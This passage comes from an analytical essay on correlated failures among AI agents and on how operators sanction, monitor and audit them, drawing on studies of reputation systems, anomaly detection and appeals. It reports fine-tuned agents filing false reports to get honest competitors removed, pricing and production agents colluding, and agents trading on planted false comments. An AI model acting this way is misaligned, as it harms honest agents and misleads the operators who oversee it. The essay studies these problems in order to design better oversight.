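Other tasks give similar results. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), evaluations from five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough numerical estimates. Their errors correlated at 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of extreme items, and models from the same family were not detectably more alike than others. An audit of the answer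 key flagged 5.5% of items as possible mistakes, but removing them changed the shared errors only slightly.

Forecasts appear to be even more alike, but the correlation between their errors is hard to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The errors of each pair of models correlated at 0.77 on average, and at 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

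Forecasters' errors are measured against the same outcomes, so they can correlate even when the forecasts are unrelated. If half of the events happen and two forecasters pick random numbers between 0 and 1, their errors will correlate at 0.75. Real forecasts contain information, so 0.75 isn't the right baseline for these models, but the example shows that a high correlation doesn't prove they share a bias. Spiro compares 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, which he takes from earlier research. Human forecasts on the same 568 questions would have been a better comparison.

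### What happens when similar agents trade in one market?

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied similarity in actions. They had seven models each respond to 64 trading scenarios that varied in recent price movements, analysts' views and the gap between an asset's price and its true value. They estimated how strongly each model traded to close the gap, subtracted that part of its trading, and compared what remained across all 21 pairs of models.

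Pairs of models that scored higher on general capability tests had more similar remainders. Sharing a provider made no detectable difference. The 21 pairs involve only seven models, so they are not independent observations, and few of them can share a provider. Averaging over any number of such models would still leave about half the variance of a single one (0.010 compared with 0.021), which is about what averaging two independent traders would leave. The remainder isn't necessarily error, because a trader may be right to respond to recent price movements.

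In a simulated market, copies of one model traded alongside traders that bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The price followed the true value more closely when more of the traders were AI agents. The agents' similarity helped in this test because they all had accurate information and traded in the right direction.

In another version, every agent read eight comments in each round claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When only AI agents traded, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as when only random traders did. With harmless comments, every trade moved the price towards the true value. With the false comments, only 68% of trades did so for a Gemini model, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

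The simulation doesn't isolate the effect of sameness. Each agent would have traded badly on false information even if it were alone in the market, and a mix of equally gullible models might have done just as much damage. An experimenter could separate the effect of sameness from that of gullibility by giving the agents different false comments, so that some traded too high and others too low. If most of the damage disappeared, the original damage would have come mostly from the agents making errors in the same direction.

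### How much could a sanction add?

None of these studies penalised agents for being different. The similarity they measured comes from what the models had in common before they interacted, whereas a penalty would make agents similar through imitation or selection. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) distinguish two such problems in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, using "monoculture collapse" for similar models that share vulnerabilities and "conformity bias" for agents that reinforce each other's errors.

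Shared models and training can create sameness without any contact between agents. *Picking on the Same Person* found that systems trained on more of the same data reliably produced more similar outcomes for the same people, while sharing an underlying model had mixed effects. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, explain why rerunning the training often doesn't remove this sameness. Suppose one in 1,000 cases is of a certain kind, and every model learns from the same 1,000 examples. There is a 37% chance that the examples include no case of that kind, which would leave every model without the same evidence however many times the developer repeats the training. To get that chance below 1%, the developer would need about 4,600 examples.

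Repetition does help when the error comes from randomness in the method. In the estimation study, repeated answers from one small model varied independently around its average answer to each question. Averaging many answers would remove this random variation but leave any error in the model's average answer.

A simple calculation shows how much imitation could add. Suppose a sanction makes each agent replace a share *s* of its answers with those of one prominent peer, and that the peer is neither better nor worse than the rest. Two agents then match completely whenever both copy, which happens on a share *s*² of tasks. On other tasks, their failures are as correlated as before. The new correlation is

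ρ′ = ρ + *s*²(1 − ρ)

The table assumes that 100 agents each copy half of their answers.

| Correlation before | Correlation after | Equivalent independent agents before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 100 | 3.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 9.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.39, as among Kohli's judges | 0.54 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 1.25 | 1.17 |

By this measure, penalising outliers does the most damage to a group of different models, because copies of one model have little independence to lose. Mixing models wouldn't prevent this loss of independence, because agents from every developer would face the same penalty and the same norm.

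However, an average correlation can hide how much a few outliers matter. Suppose 95 of the 100 agents use one method, which fails for all of them on the same 5% of tasks. The other five use a second method, which also fails on 5% of tasks, but independently of the first. All 100 agents then fail together on only 0.25% of tasks. If a sanction makes the five switch, all 100 fail together on 5% of tasks, 20 times as often, though the average correlation only rises from 0.90 to 1. The five outliers can only help if somebody looks into their disagreements, since they would be outvoted every time.

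A researcher could measure the effect directly by recording which tasks each agent fails. Comparing an outlier penalty with a random penalty, as proposed earlier for measuring conformity, would also show how much more correlated the outlier penalty makes the agents' failures. The common method would have to fail on some of the tasks, or the agents' conformity would appear harmless.

### The parallel with banks

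Regulators have faced a similar problem with banks. Before the 2008 financial crisis, much of their work assumed that a financial system is stable if each institution in it is stable, which *Risk Entanglement in the Finance-State Nexus* describes as a "fallacy of composition". Wagner showed in 2010 that when banks diversify, each becomes safer but a joint crisis can become more likely. In 2011, Beale and colleagues described the resulting dilemma for regulators, who want each bank to spread its risks but don't want all banks to spread them in the same way.

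In a hypothetical example, two banks can each absorb a loss of 5. Each owns a set of loans with an 8% chance of losing 6 and a 2% chance of losing 12, and the two sets are independent. Each bank then swaps half of its loans for half of the other's.

| Event | Each bank owns one set | Each bank owns half of both |
|---|---|---|
| A particular bank fails | 10% | 4.6% |
| At least one bank fails | 19% | 4.6% |
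| Both banks fail | 1% | 4.6% |

After the swap, each bank loses only 3 when one set loses 6, so both survive. But a loss of 12 on either set now makes both banks fail. Swapping is still better unless a joint failure does more than five times as much harm as a single failure. It could, because customers of one failed bank can turn to another, but they have nowhere to go when all the banks fail.

AI agents differ from banks in at least two ways. Diversifying makes each bank safer, so regulators have to weigh that benefit against the risk of banks failing together. An honest outlier agent that gives up a suitable method to avoid a penalty may become less reliable, and the group would then have a less reliable member as well as a higher risk of joint failure. Regulators can also see from banks' accounts which loans the banks have in common, while an operator may not discover that its agents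 share a flaw until they all fail.

In other respects, agents are easier to deal with than banks. An operator that finds a flaw in one copy of a model can correct every copy at once, and can usually restart failed agents within minutes. Agents that work separately can also fail on the same task without making each other's failures worse, while a bank's failure can bring down its creditors. Agent failures are most like bank failures when the agents depend on each other's results or their mistakes cannot be undone.

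### Do critics overstate the danger of monoculture?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reject one of the best-known objections to monoculture, that people turned down by one firm's algorithm will be turned down everywhere if all firms use it. They point out that the number of people left without a job depends on the number of jobs. If two firms each hire one of three candidates, one candidate is left out whether or not the firms share a ranking. If the rankings are random, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left out either way.

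Kim and colleagues also simulated firms that each ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been independent. Hedden and Raghavan would answer that interviews matter mainly when they change who gets a job, and the number of jobs is the same in both cases.

That argument doesn't apply to agents that look for errors. When one candidate loses a job, another gets it, but if 100 agents all miss the same security flaw, nobody finds it.

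Hedden and Raghavan accept that a variety of algorithms uses information better than one algorithm of similar quality, and that a single algorithm tends to favour familiar options over ones it could learn from. They reply that combining the different algorithms into one larger system would do at least as well, though they doubt that this is always practical. Their reply applies to AI agents only if the agents differ. Kohli's better methods of combining the nine judges' votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. A sanction that removed unusual methods would leave even less variety to combine.

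Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise a statistical objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, which is that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose that one task in ten is hard, that each agent has a 50% chance of failing a hard task, and that no agent ever fails the others. Each agent then fails 5% of tasks overall. The agents' errors are independent on any given task, but their failures correlate at 0.47 across all tasks.

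Jo and colleagues therefore estimated how difficult each question was and how able each model was, using the formula

P(model *j* answers question *i* correctly) = Φ(*a*ᵢθⱼ + *d*ᵢ)

where Φ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Here θⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ is how easy the question is, and *a*ᵢ is how sharply the question separates able models from weak ones. They applied it to the same two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. Once the formula allowed for difficulty, most of the excess agreement between models shrank considerably, and some of it became slightly negative.

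But Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question looks hard if all the models make the same mistake on it. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlations almost vanished, and they returned as the researchers added models from other companies. Sameness is therefore hardest to detect among the models that are most alike. An operator that runs copies of one model would have this problem, because it couldn't tell a hard task from a flaw that all its agents share.

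Kohli's study partly avoids the circularity because it measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about each item. Difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the panel and independent judges when items were sorted into three levels, and 13.5% when they were sorted into ten. The study is therefore the stronger evidence that models share mistakes beyond what difficulty explains, although an item that people find easy can still be hard for a model.

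The cause of the correlation also affects whether an operator can notice failures. In the example with hard tasks, about half of the agents fail each hard task, so the operator can see that they disagree. If the same correlation came from agents behaving identically, all 100 would fail together on about 2.4% of tasks, and the operator would see no disagreement.

In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt tested 50 language models for two opposite problems, that all models will decide alike and that equally accurate models will treat the same person differently for no good reason. They found something in between, as the models were similar but changing the prompt produced some variety. This suggests that an operator can get some variety from a single model, which fits Ballestero and colleagues' finding that personas made copies agree less.

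Work that looks similar can also come from different reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) compared programs entered in contests on Kaggle, a data-science website. The wording of the code became more alike as AI assistants spread, but the study found no evidence that the approaches did. A sanction based on surface features, such as the number of tool calls, might likewise make agents look alike while they still solved problems differently. Their failures would then be less correlated than one would expect from their anomaly scores.

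### When everyone copies a better method

Sameness can be worth its risks if the shared method is good enough. Suppose 100 independent agents each fail on 5% of tasks, and all of them switch to a method that fails on 2%, but for every agent at once. The average number of failures per task falls from five to two. If each failure costs 1 unit and a failure of the whole group costs an extra *C*, the switch pays when

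2 + 0.02*C* < 5

so *C* must be below 150. For routine work that users can check and redo, a joint failure is unlikely to cost that much, and the agents should all use the better method. The answer is different if the agents vote on each task. A majority of the original 100 would almost never be wrong, so the "better" method would raise the group's error rate from practically zero to 2%.

An operator could keep the average number of failures low and make it rare for every agent to fail at once by leaving a few agents on the old method. If five of the 100 agents keep it and their failures stay independent, the average rises only from 2 failures per task to 2.15, and all 100 fail together less than once in a million tasks instead of once in 50. But those five would be outliers, and a detector that compared them with their peers would probably flag them.

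A sanction might also stop the better method from spreading, since the first agent to try it is an outlier. The sanction favours whatever most agents are doing, so it speeds up adoption of the better method only if most agents already use it when the sanction begins.

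## Can harmful agents be stopped without punishing difference?

An operator can also penalise agents only for breaking a rule, regardless of how unusual their behaviour is. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested such penalties on language-model agents competing in three simulated environments. Every agent read the rules and could report others for breaking them. The only penalty was removal, after which an agent earned nothing more.

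| Environment | What the agents do | What they compete for | Source of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media marketing | Write posts that promote a product | Votes from 64 simulated users | Meta's advertising policies |
| Chatbot services | Answer the same request as a rival | More votes than the rival from five simulated users | OpenAI's usage policies and terms |
| Fishing | Decide how much to catch in a shared lake | Fish | A United Nations code for responsible fishing |

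Half of the agents in each population were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of the bad agents by fine-tuning (further training) copies of a Qwen model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three environments. The matching good agents had the same amount of training on good advice and secure code. Other bad agents got one of three prompts, which ranged from an instruction to win at all costs to an explicit instruction to misuse the reporting system. With one fine-tuned and three prompted types of bad agent in each of the three environments, there were 12 settings.

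Another model, GPT-5 mini, labeled which agents had broken a rule. It agreed with a more expensive judge on 81% to 89% of agents and tended to miss violations, so some agents counted as wrongly removed may have broken a rule.

### Five ways to act on a report

The first mechanism removes any agent that another agent reports. In the marketing and chatbot environments, the fine-tuned bad agents filed many false reports against their competitors, and the mechanism removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. Nobody had trained or told the bad agents to misuse the system. In the fishing environment, their reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that the agents acted out of self-interest, since an agent that overfishes hurts everyone who shares the lake.

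Under the second mechanism, a small language model compares the reported agent's recent actions with the rules, and the agent is removed only if this check finds a clear violation. There is no penalty for a false report, so the reporter can file another in the next round. The third mechanism therefore also removes any reporter whose report fails the check. This discourages false reports, but it can also remove an honest agent for one mistaken report, or for reporting a real violation that the check missed.

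The last two mechanisms give each reporter a reputation. If the check has confirmed *v* of an agent's reports and rejected *f* of them, the simpler scheme sets

reputation = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*)

A new agent starts at 2/3. When it reports another agent, its reputation is added to that agent's suspicion score, and the check runs only once the score reaches 2/3. The escalating scheme makes each rejected report cost more than the one before:

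reputation = (2 + *v*) / [3 + *v* + 3(1 + 2 + … + *f*)]

The table shows what happens to an agent with no confirmed reports, and how many reports from agents with the same record are needed to trigger a check.

| Rejected reports | Simple reputation | Reports needed | Escalating reputation | Reports needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.17 | 4 |
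| 3 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.10 | 7 |

Under both schemes, a false report reduces the reporter's influence but never removes it. A bad agent can try to protect its reputation by mixing true reports with false ones. Under the simple scheme, an agent can make up to 100 false reports out of 300 without its reputation ending below its starting value, compared with only 9 under the escalating scheme.

### Which mechanism worked best?

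Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism by how much more likely it was to remove rule-breakers than innocent agents. Random removal would score 1. A score of 2 means, roughly, that the mechanism removed twice as large a share of rule-breakers as of innocent agents.

| Mechanism | Marketing, fine-tuned | Chatbots, fine-tuned | Fishing, fine-tuned | Lowest of 12 settings | Settings where it was best |
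|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Remove after a check | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 | 2 |
| Also remove failed reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 | 5 |
| Simple reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Escalating reputation | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 | 4 |

Removing agents whose reports failed a check worked best in five settings. In all five, the prompts had hinted at misuse or ordered it, so bad agents filed false reports that exposed them. With fine-tuned chatbots, this method did worse than removing agents at random. Ye and Steinhardt attribute its wrongful removals to honest agents' mistakes and errors in the check.

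The escalating scheme came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and third in the other. Operators rarely know in advance what kind of bad agent they will face, so this consistency is probably more useful than a higher score in some settings. In eight settings, the scheme also needed less computing for checks than the second mechanism.

The reputation formula could be too harsh over longer periods. Suppose the check rejects 5% of an honest agent's reports. The agent's reputation is still 0.68 after 100 reports, but it falls to 0.20 after 1,000, because the penalties keep growing. The experiments ran for only 15 rounds, too few to show this. An agent that notices violations the check misses would lose influence fastest. Letting old mistakes expire would reduce the problem.

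Ye and Steinhardt measured wrongful removals but not diversity, so their results don't show whether the remaining agents used varied methods. A check against written rules should treat an honest outlier better than an anomaly score does, because it doesn't compare the agent with its peers. But peers still choose whom to report. If an unusual agent is reported ten times and each check independently has a 5% chance of wrongly condemning it, its chance of removal is about 40%. Honest agents would also make up a larger share of those removed in most deployments, where far fewer than half of the agents are bad.

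### Investigating before penalising

Operators have several other ways to protect honest outliers, but researchers have tested only some of them on AI agents.

| Design option | Evidence from AI agents |
|---|---|
| Treat an anomaly as a reason to investigate | Partly tested: a second check reduced false alarms |
| Require evidence of harm | Tested for wrongful removals |
| Compare agents only on the same task | Proposed only |
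| Use graduated, reversible penalties | Tested as part of a larger package |
| Allow appeals | Proposed only |
| Protect room for experiments | Proposed only |
| Audit correlation across the population | Measured, but not tested as a safeguard |

The simplest option is to investigate an anomaly before deciding whether to penalize the agent. The survey *Agent System Operations* (2026) describes anomaly detection as a way to narrow the search before investigating the cause. In *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026) propose a standard way to keep the two steps separate. A monitoring agent can mark another agent as "under review". A coordinator then compares this alert with other evidence, may question the agent, and either quarantines it or returns it to normal.

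The protocol is a first draft, but LumiMAS's second stage supports the general idea, because reviewing each flagged log removed many false alarms. Review takes reviewers' time, though, and a bad agent can do harm while it waits for review. A public review may also act as a penalty, because other agents might stop sending work to the agent under review. Bito and colleagues' experiment suggests that expecting to be judged can be enough to make some models conform.

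Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, suggest matching the response to the strength of the evidence. A weak signal would lead to closer scrutiny, a stronger one to an audit and perhaps limits on communication, and only strong evidence to a sanction. The middle step may restrict an innocent agent, so it should be short.

They also recommend random audits. Harmful agents may learn to look ordinary, which weakens any detector that relies on unusual behaviour. Random audits cover ordinary agents too and don't single out honest outliers. If an operator inspects 2% of runs at random and an agent has done harm in 100 runs, the audit has an 87% chance of including at least one of them, though the inspector still has to recognise the harm.

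### Requiring evidence of harm

Ye and Steinhardt's second mechanism, which checks reports against the rules before removing anyone, tests this option directly. It improved the score in at least 11 of the 12 settings. The main drawback is that somebody has to write the rules first, and a new kind of harm may not break any of them. If no rule covers a dangerous action, an operator could still pause it for review without penalising the agent.

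Sometimes a deviation measures harm directly. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Chica and colleagues on simple learning programs that set prices for competing platforms. The programs learned to collude by keeping prices high. When they lost reward for charging more than the market average, but not for charging less, collusion fell sharply, and it almost disappeared under large penalties.

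A one-sided penalty like this does not punish harmless differences, but it works only where the operator knows which direction is harmful. For example, nobody could say in advance whether 30 tool calls are worse than 10. Idowu and colleagues also warn that aggressive penalties for coordination could make agents too cautious to cooperate when cooperation is useful.

### Comparing agents on the same task

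Much of what looks unusual in a mixed population of agents comes from differences in their work. Suppose billing agents make a median of 10 tool calls, with a typical distance of 4 from that median, and agents that diagnose technical faults make a median of 30, with a typical distance of 8. A technical agent that makes 32 calls has an anomaly score of 5.5 against the billing agents but only 0.25 against its own group.

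Evidence for this option comes from computer security. *ProvAgent* (2026) compares each running program's behaviour with that expected of its kind. It caught critical attack activity with far fewer false alarms than several general anomaly detectors. Most of its false alarms came from programs of different kinds that behaved alike, which suggests that narrow categories are hard to keep apart.

Small groups also give unreliable baselines. With 15 agents in a group, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 19%, so a limit meant to be 2 standard deviations could easily fall at 1.6 or 2.4. Separate monitoring can miss problems that span groups. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of 45 customer service agents split between three monitoring teams. Each team might see normal behaviour and miss a pattern across all three.

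This comparison doesn't help an agent that has found a better way to do the same task. The trip planner with the weather tool would still look unusual next to other trip planners.

### Smaller penalties, and ways to reverse them

A small first penalty gives an honest agent less reason to conform. In the earlier example, the agent retreated from 1.8σ to 1.59σ to reduce its risk of being blocked. If the penalty for crossing the uncertain limit were a tenth as severe, the agent would retreat only to 1.75σ. This assumes that the first penalty doesn't make a heavier one much more likely.

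Idowu and colleagues propose three levels of sanction: restricting an agent to low-value work, removing it for a fixed period, and banning it permanently. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly proposes narrowing an agent's permissions in proportion to a verified breach and restoring them once the agent has remedied it.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a system with reversible penalties. Pairs of language models ran competing firms and repeatedly decided how much of several products to make. They could collude by dividing the products between them. In one version, public rules set the penalties and the ways to return to good standing, and software enforced the rules using evidence from the market. Severe collusion occurred in 5.6% of the 90 runs, compared with 50% without any governance. A written ban in the prompt made no reliable difference.

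The experiment tested all these features together, so it can't show how much the route back to good standing contributed. The evidence could also mislead, because a firm that specialises in one product because it makes it well might look like a firm that has divided the market with a competitor.

Milder penalties may deter harmful agents less. Ye and Steinhardt mention this trade-off but did not test suspension or limits on how often an agent can act. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes rules for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. Johnson notes that many agents don't remember earlier interactions, so a warning may have no effect on them and the system has to enforce penalties by restricting access. An agent without memory also can't learn from past penalties to conform.

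Johnson would also quarantine malfunctioning agents without counting this against them. The protocol treats random errors as a sign of malfunction and systematic bias as a sign of bad intent. An honest agent that consistently disagrees with its peers could therefore be mistaken for a malicious one.

### Who should hear an appeal?

An appeal gives an agent the chance to show that its unusual action was harmless. In Johnson's protocol, disputed content similarly goes to a new panel that excludes the original reviewers. The agent that raised the dispute gains reputation if it wins and loses some if it fails. Johnson simulated the protocol with 100 agents but did not test the sanctions or the limits on disputes. The protocol also lowers an agent's reputation for voting against the final decision, so it still includes a form of peer-based scoring.

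A new panel is useful only if it makes different mistakes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) calculates how often two reviewers will both be wrong. If each is wrong with probability *p* and their errors have correlation ρ, the answer is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

Suppose a second reviewer hears appeals, and each reviewer would wrongly penalise 10% of honest agents. If the reviewers' errors are independent, 1% of honest agents are wrongly penalised and then lose their appeal. This rises to 5.5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 10% if they are perfectly correlated, in which case appeals correct none of the errors. An appeal to another copy of the same model may come close to perfect correlation. A human or a different model would be better, though slower or more expensive.

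### Protected room for experiments

An operator could let agents try unusual methods where mistakes can do little damage. Idowu and colleagues propose a related approach for whole systems, which would run first in simulation, then in small trials, and then in full use. Johnson would start new agents on low-stakes topics and give a bonus to contributors whose disputed work survives review. The bonus is meant to stop agents from contributing only bland material that nobody will challenge.

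In the earlier example of 100 unusual actions, suppose that restricted permissions cap the loss from the one harmful action at 10 units. Allowing all 100 actions then yields 35 units, compared with 29.5 for checking each one and zero for suppressing them all. This assumes that the restrictions don't make the useful actions less valuable.

Bernheim's theory suggests that the operator should choose some runs at random and ask for an unusual method in them, because observers may suspect the agents if only volunteers can experiment. Observers can't infer an agent's intentions from its use of a method it was assigned. The detector also has to learn from successful experiments, or it will keep flagging the same methods when agents use them outside the protected area.

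Nobody appears to have tested this on agents that are punished for anomalies. The main risks are that harmful agents hide in the protected area and that a method works there but fails in real use.

### Auditing the whole population

The other options assess one agent at a time, so they can't show whether the agents are becoming more alike. A population audit records which tasks each agent fails and measures how strongly the failures are correlated. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten honest agents using the same model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they were right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% for one agent alone. The correlations between different models imply that ten different models would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

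A list of suppliers is a poor substitute for these measurements. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that counting providers or model families can overstate diversity, so an audit should compare the models' behaviour and test the result against actual failures. The trading results from Ross and colleagues support the same conclusion.

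*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes setting risk limits for each agent and for the whole group, and keeping an inventory of the models, prompts and tools that agents share. The inventory would show which agents a faulty update could affect, but not how similarly those agents behave.

Audits need a lot of data because the most serious joint failures are rare. In the earlier example with five outliers, all 100 agents failed together on 0.25% of tasks. An operator would need about 1,200 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure. An audit's result also depends on how the auditor defines independence and which models and tasks are included, as Jo and colleagues showed.

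Running the same audit before and after introducing a sanction would reduce that problem, because the definition stays fixed. If the correlation rises, the operator can relax the sanction or bring in different models. Penalising the agents that look most alike would be a mistake, because it would again make an agent's reward depend on what its peers do.

### Why not just tell agents to stand firm?

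An operator could also try to make the agents less willing to follow a majority. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested six ways of doing this on 23 open models. It measured resistance, the share of correct answers a model keeps when its peers all give the same wrong answer, and receptivity, the share of wrong answers it corrects when its peers are all right. The table shows changes in percentage points on a test of general knowledge.

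| Instruction to the model | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| Reflect before answering | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Decide on the merits, favouring neither side | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Reason step by step, on questions it can work out | +7.2 | +9.6 |
| Reason step by step, on questions of recall | +0.9 | −1.3 |

Instructions that made models more resistant to bad advice generally made them less open to good advice. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time by itself, and its peers always agree with each other and are right or wrong independently of it. At the measured rates, telling the model to reflect helps only if the peers are right less than about 55% of the time.

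Step-by-step reasoning improved both measures on subjects like mathematics and physics, where a model can often work out the answer without its peers. It made little difference on recall questions, and on harder science questions it had the same trade-off as the other methods. Hussain and Nielbo used scripted peers, one wording for each instruction and no multi-round discussion, so the exact figures may not apply to groups of agents in real use.

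They also found that dissent helps when it is correct. When one peer in an otherwise wrong group was correct, models gave up 15.3% of their correct answers, down from 22.8%. A dissenter with a different wrong answer had little effect.

For tasks with a checkable answer, it is better for each agent to do its own calculation or run its own test before it sees what the others think. Delayed disclosure, which Bittensor uses against copying, helps keep those answers independent. In Johnson's simulation, hiding votes until everyone had voted improved the precision of the group's decisions by more than 8 percentage points, the largest gain from any single component. The simulated agents followed fixed types of behaviour, so language models might benefit more or less.
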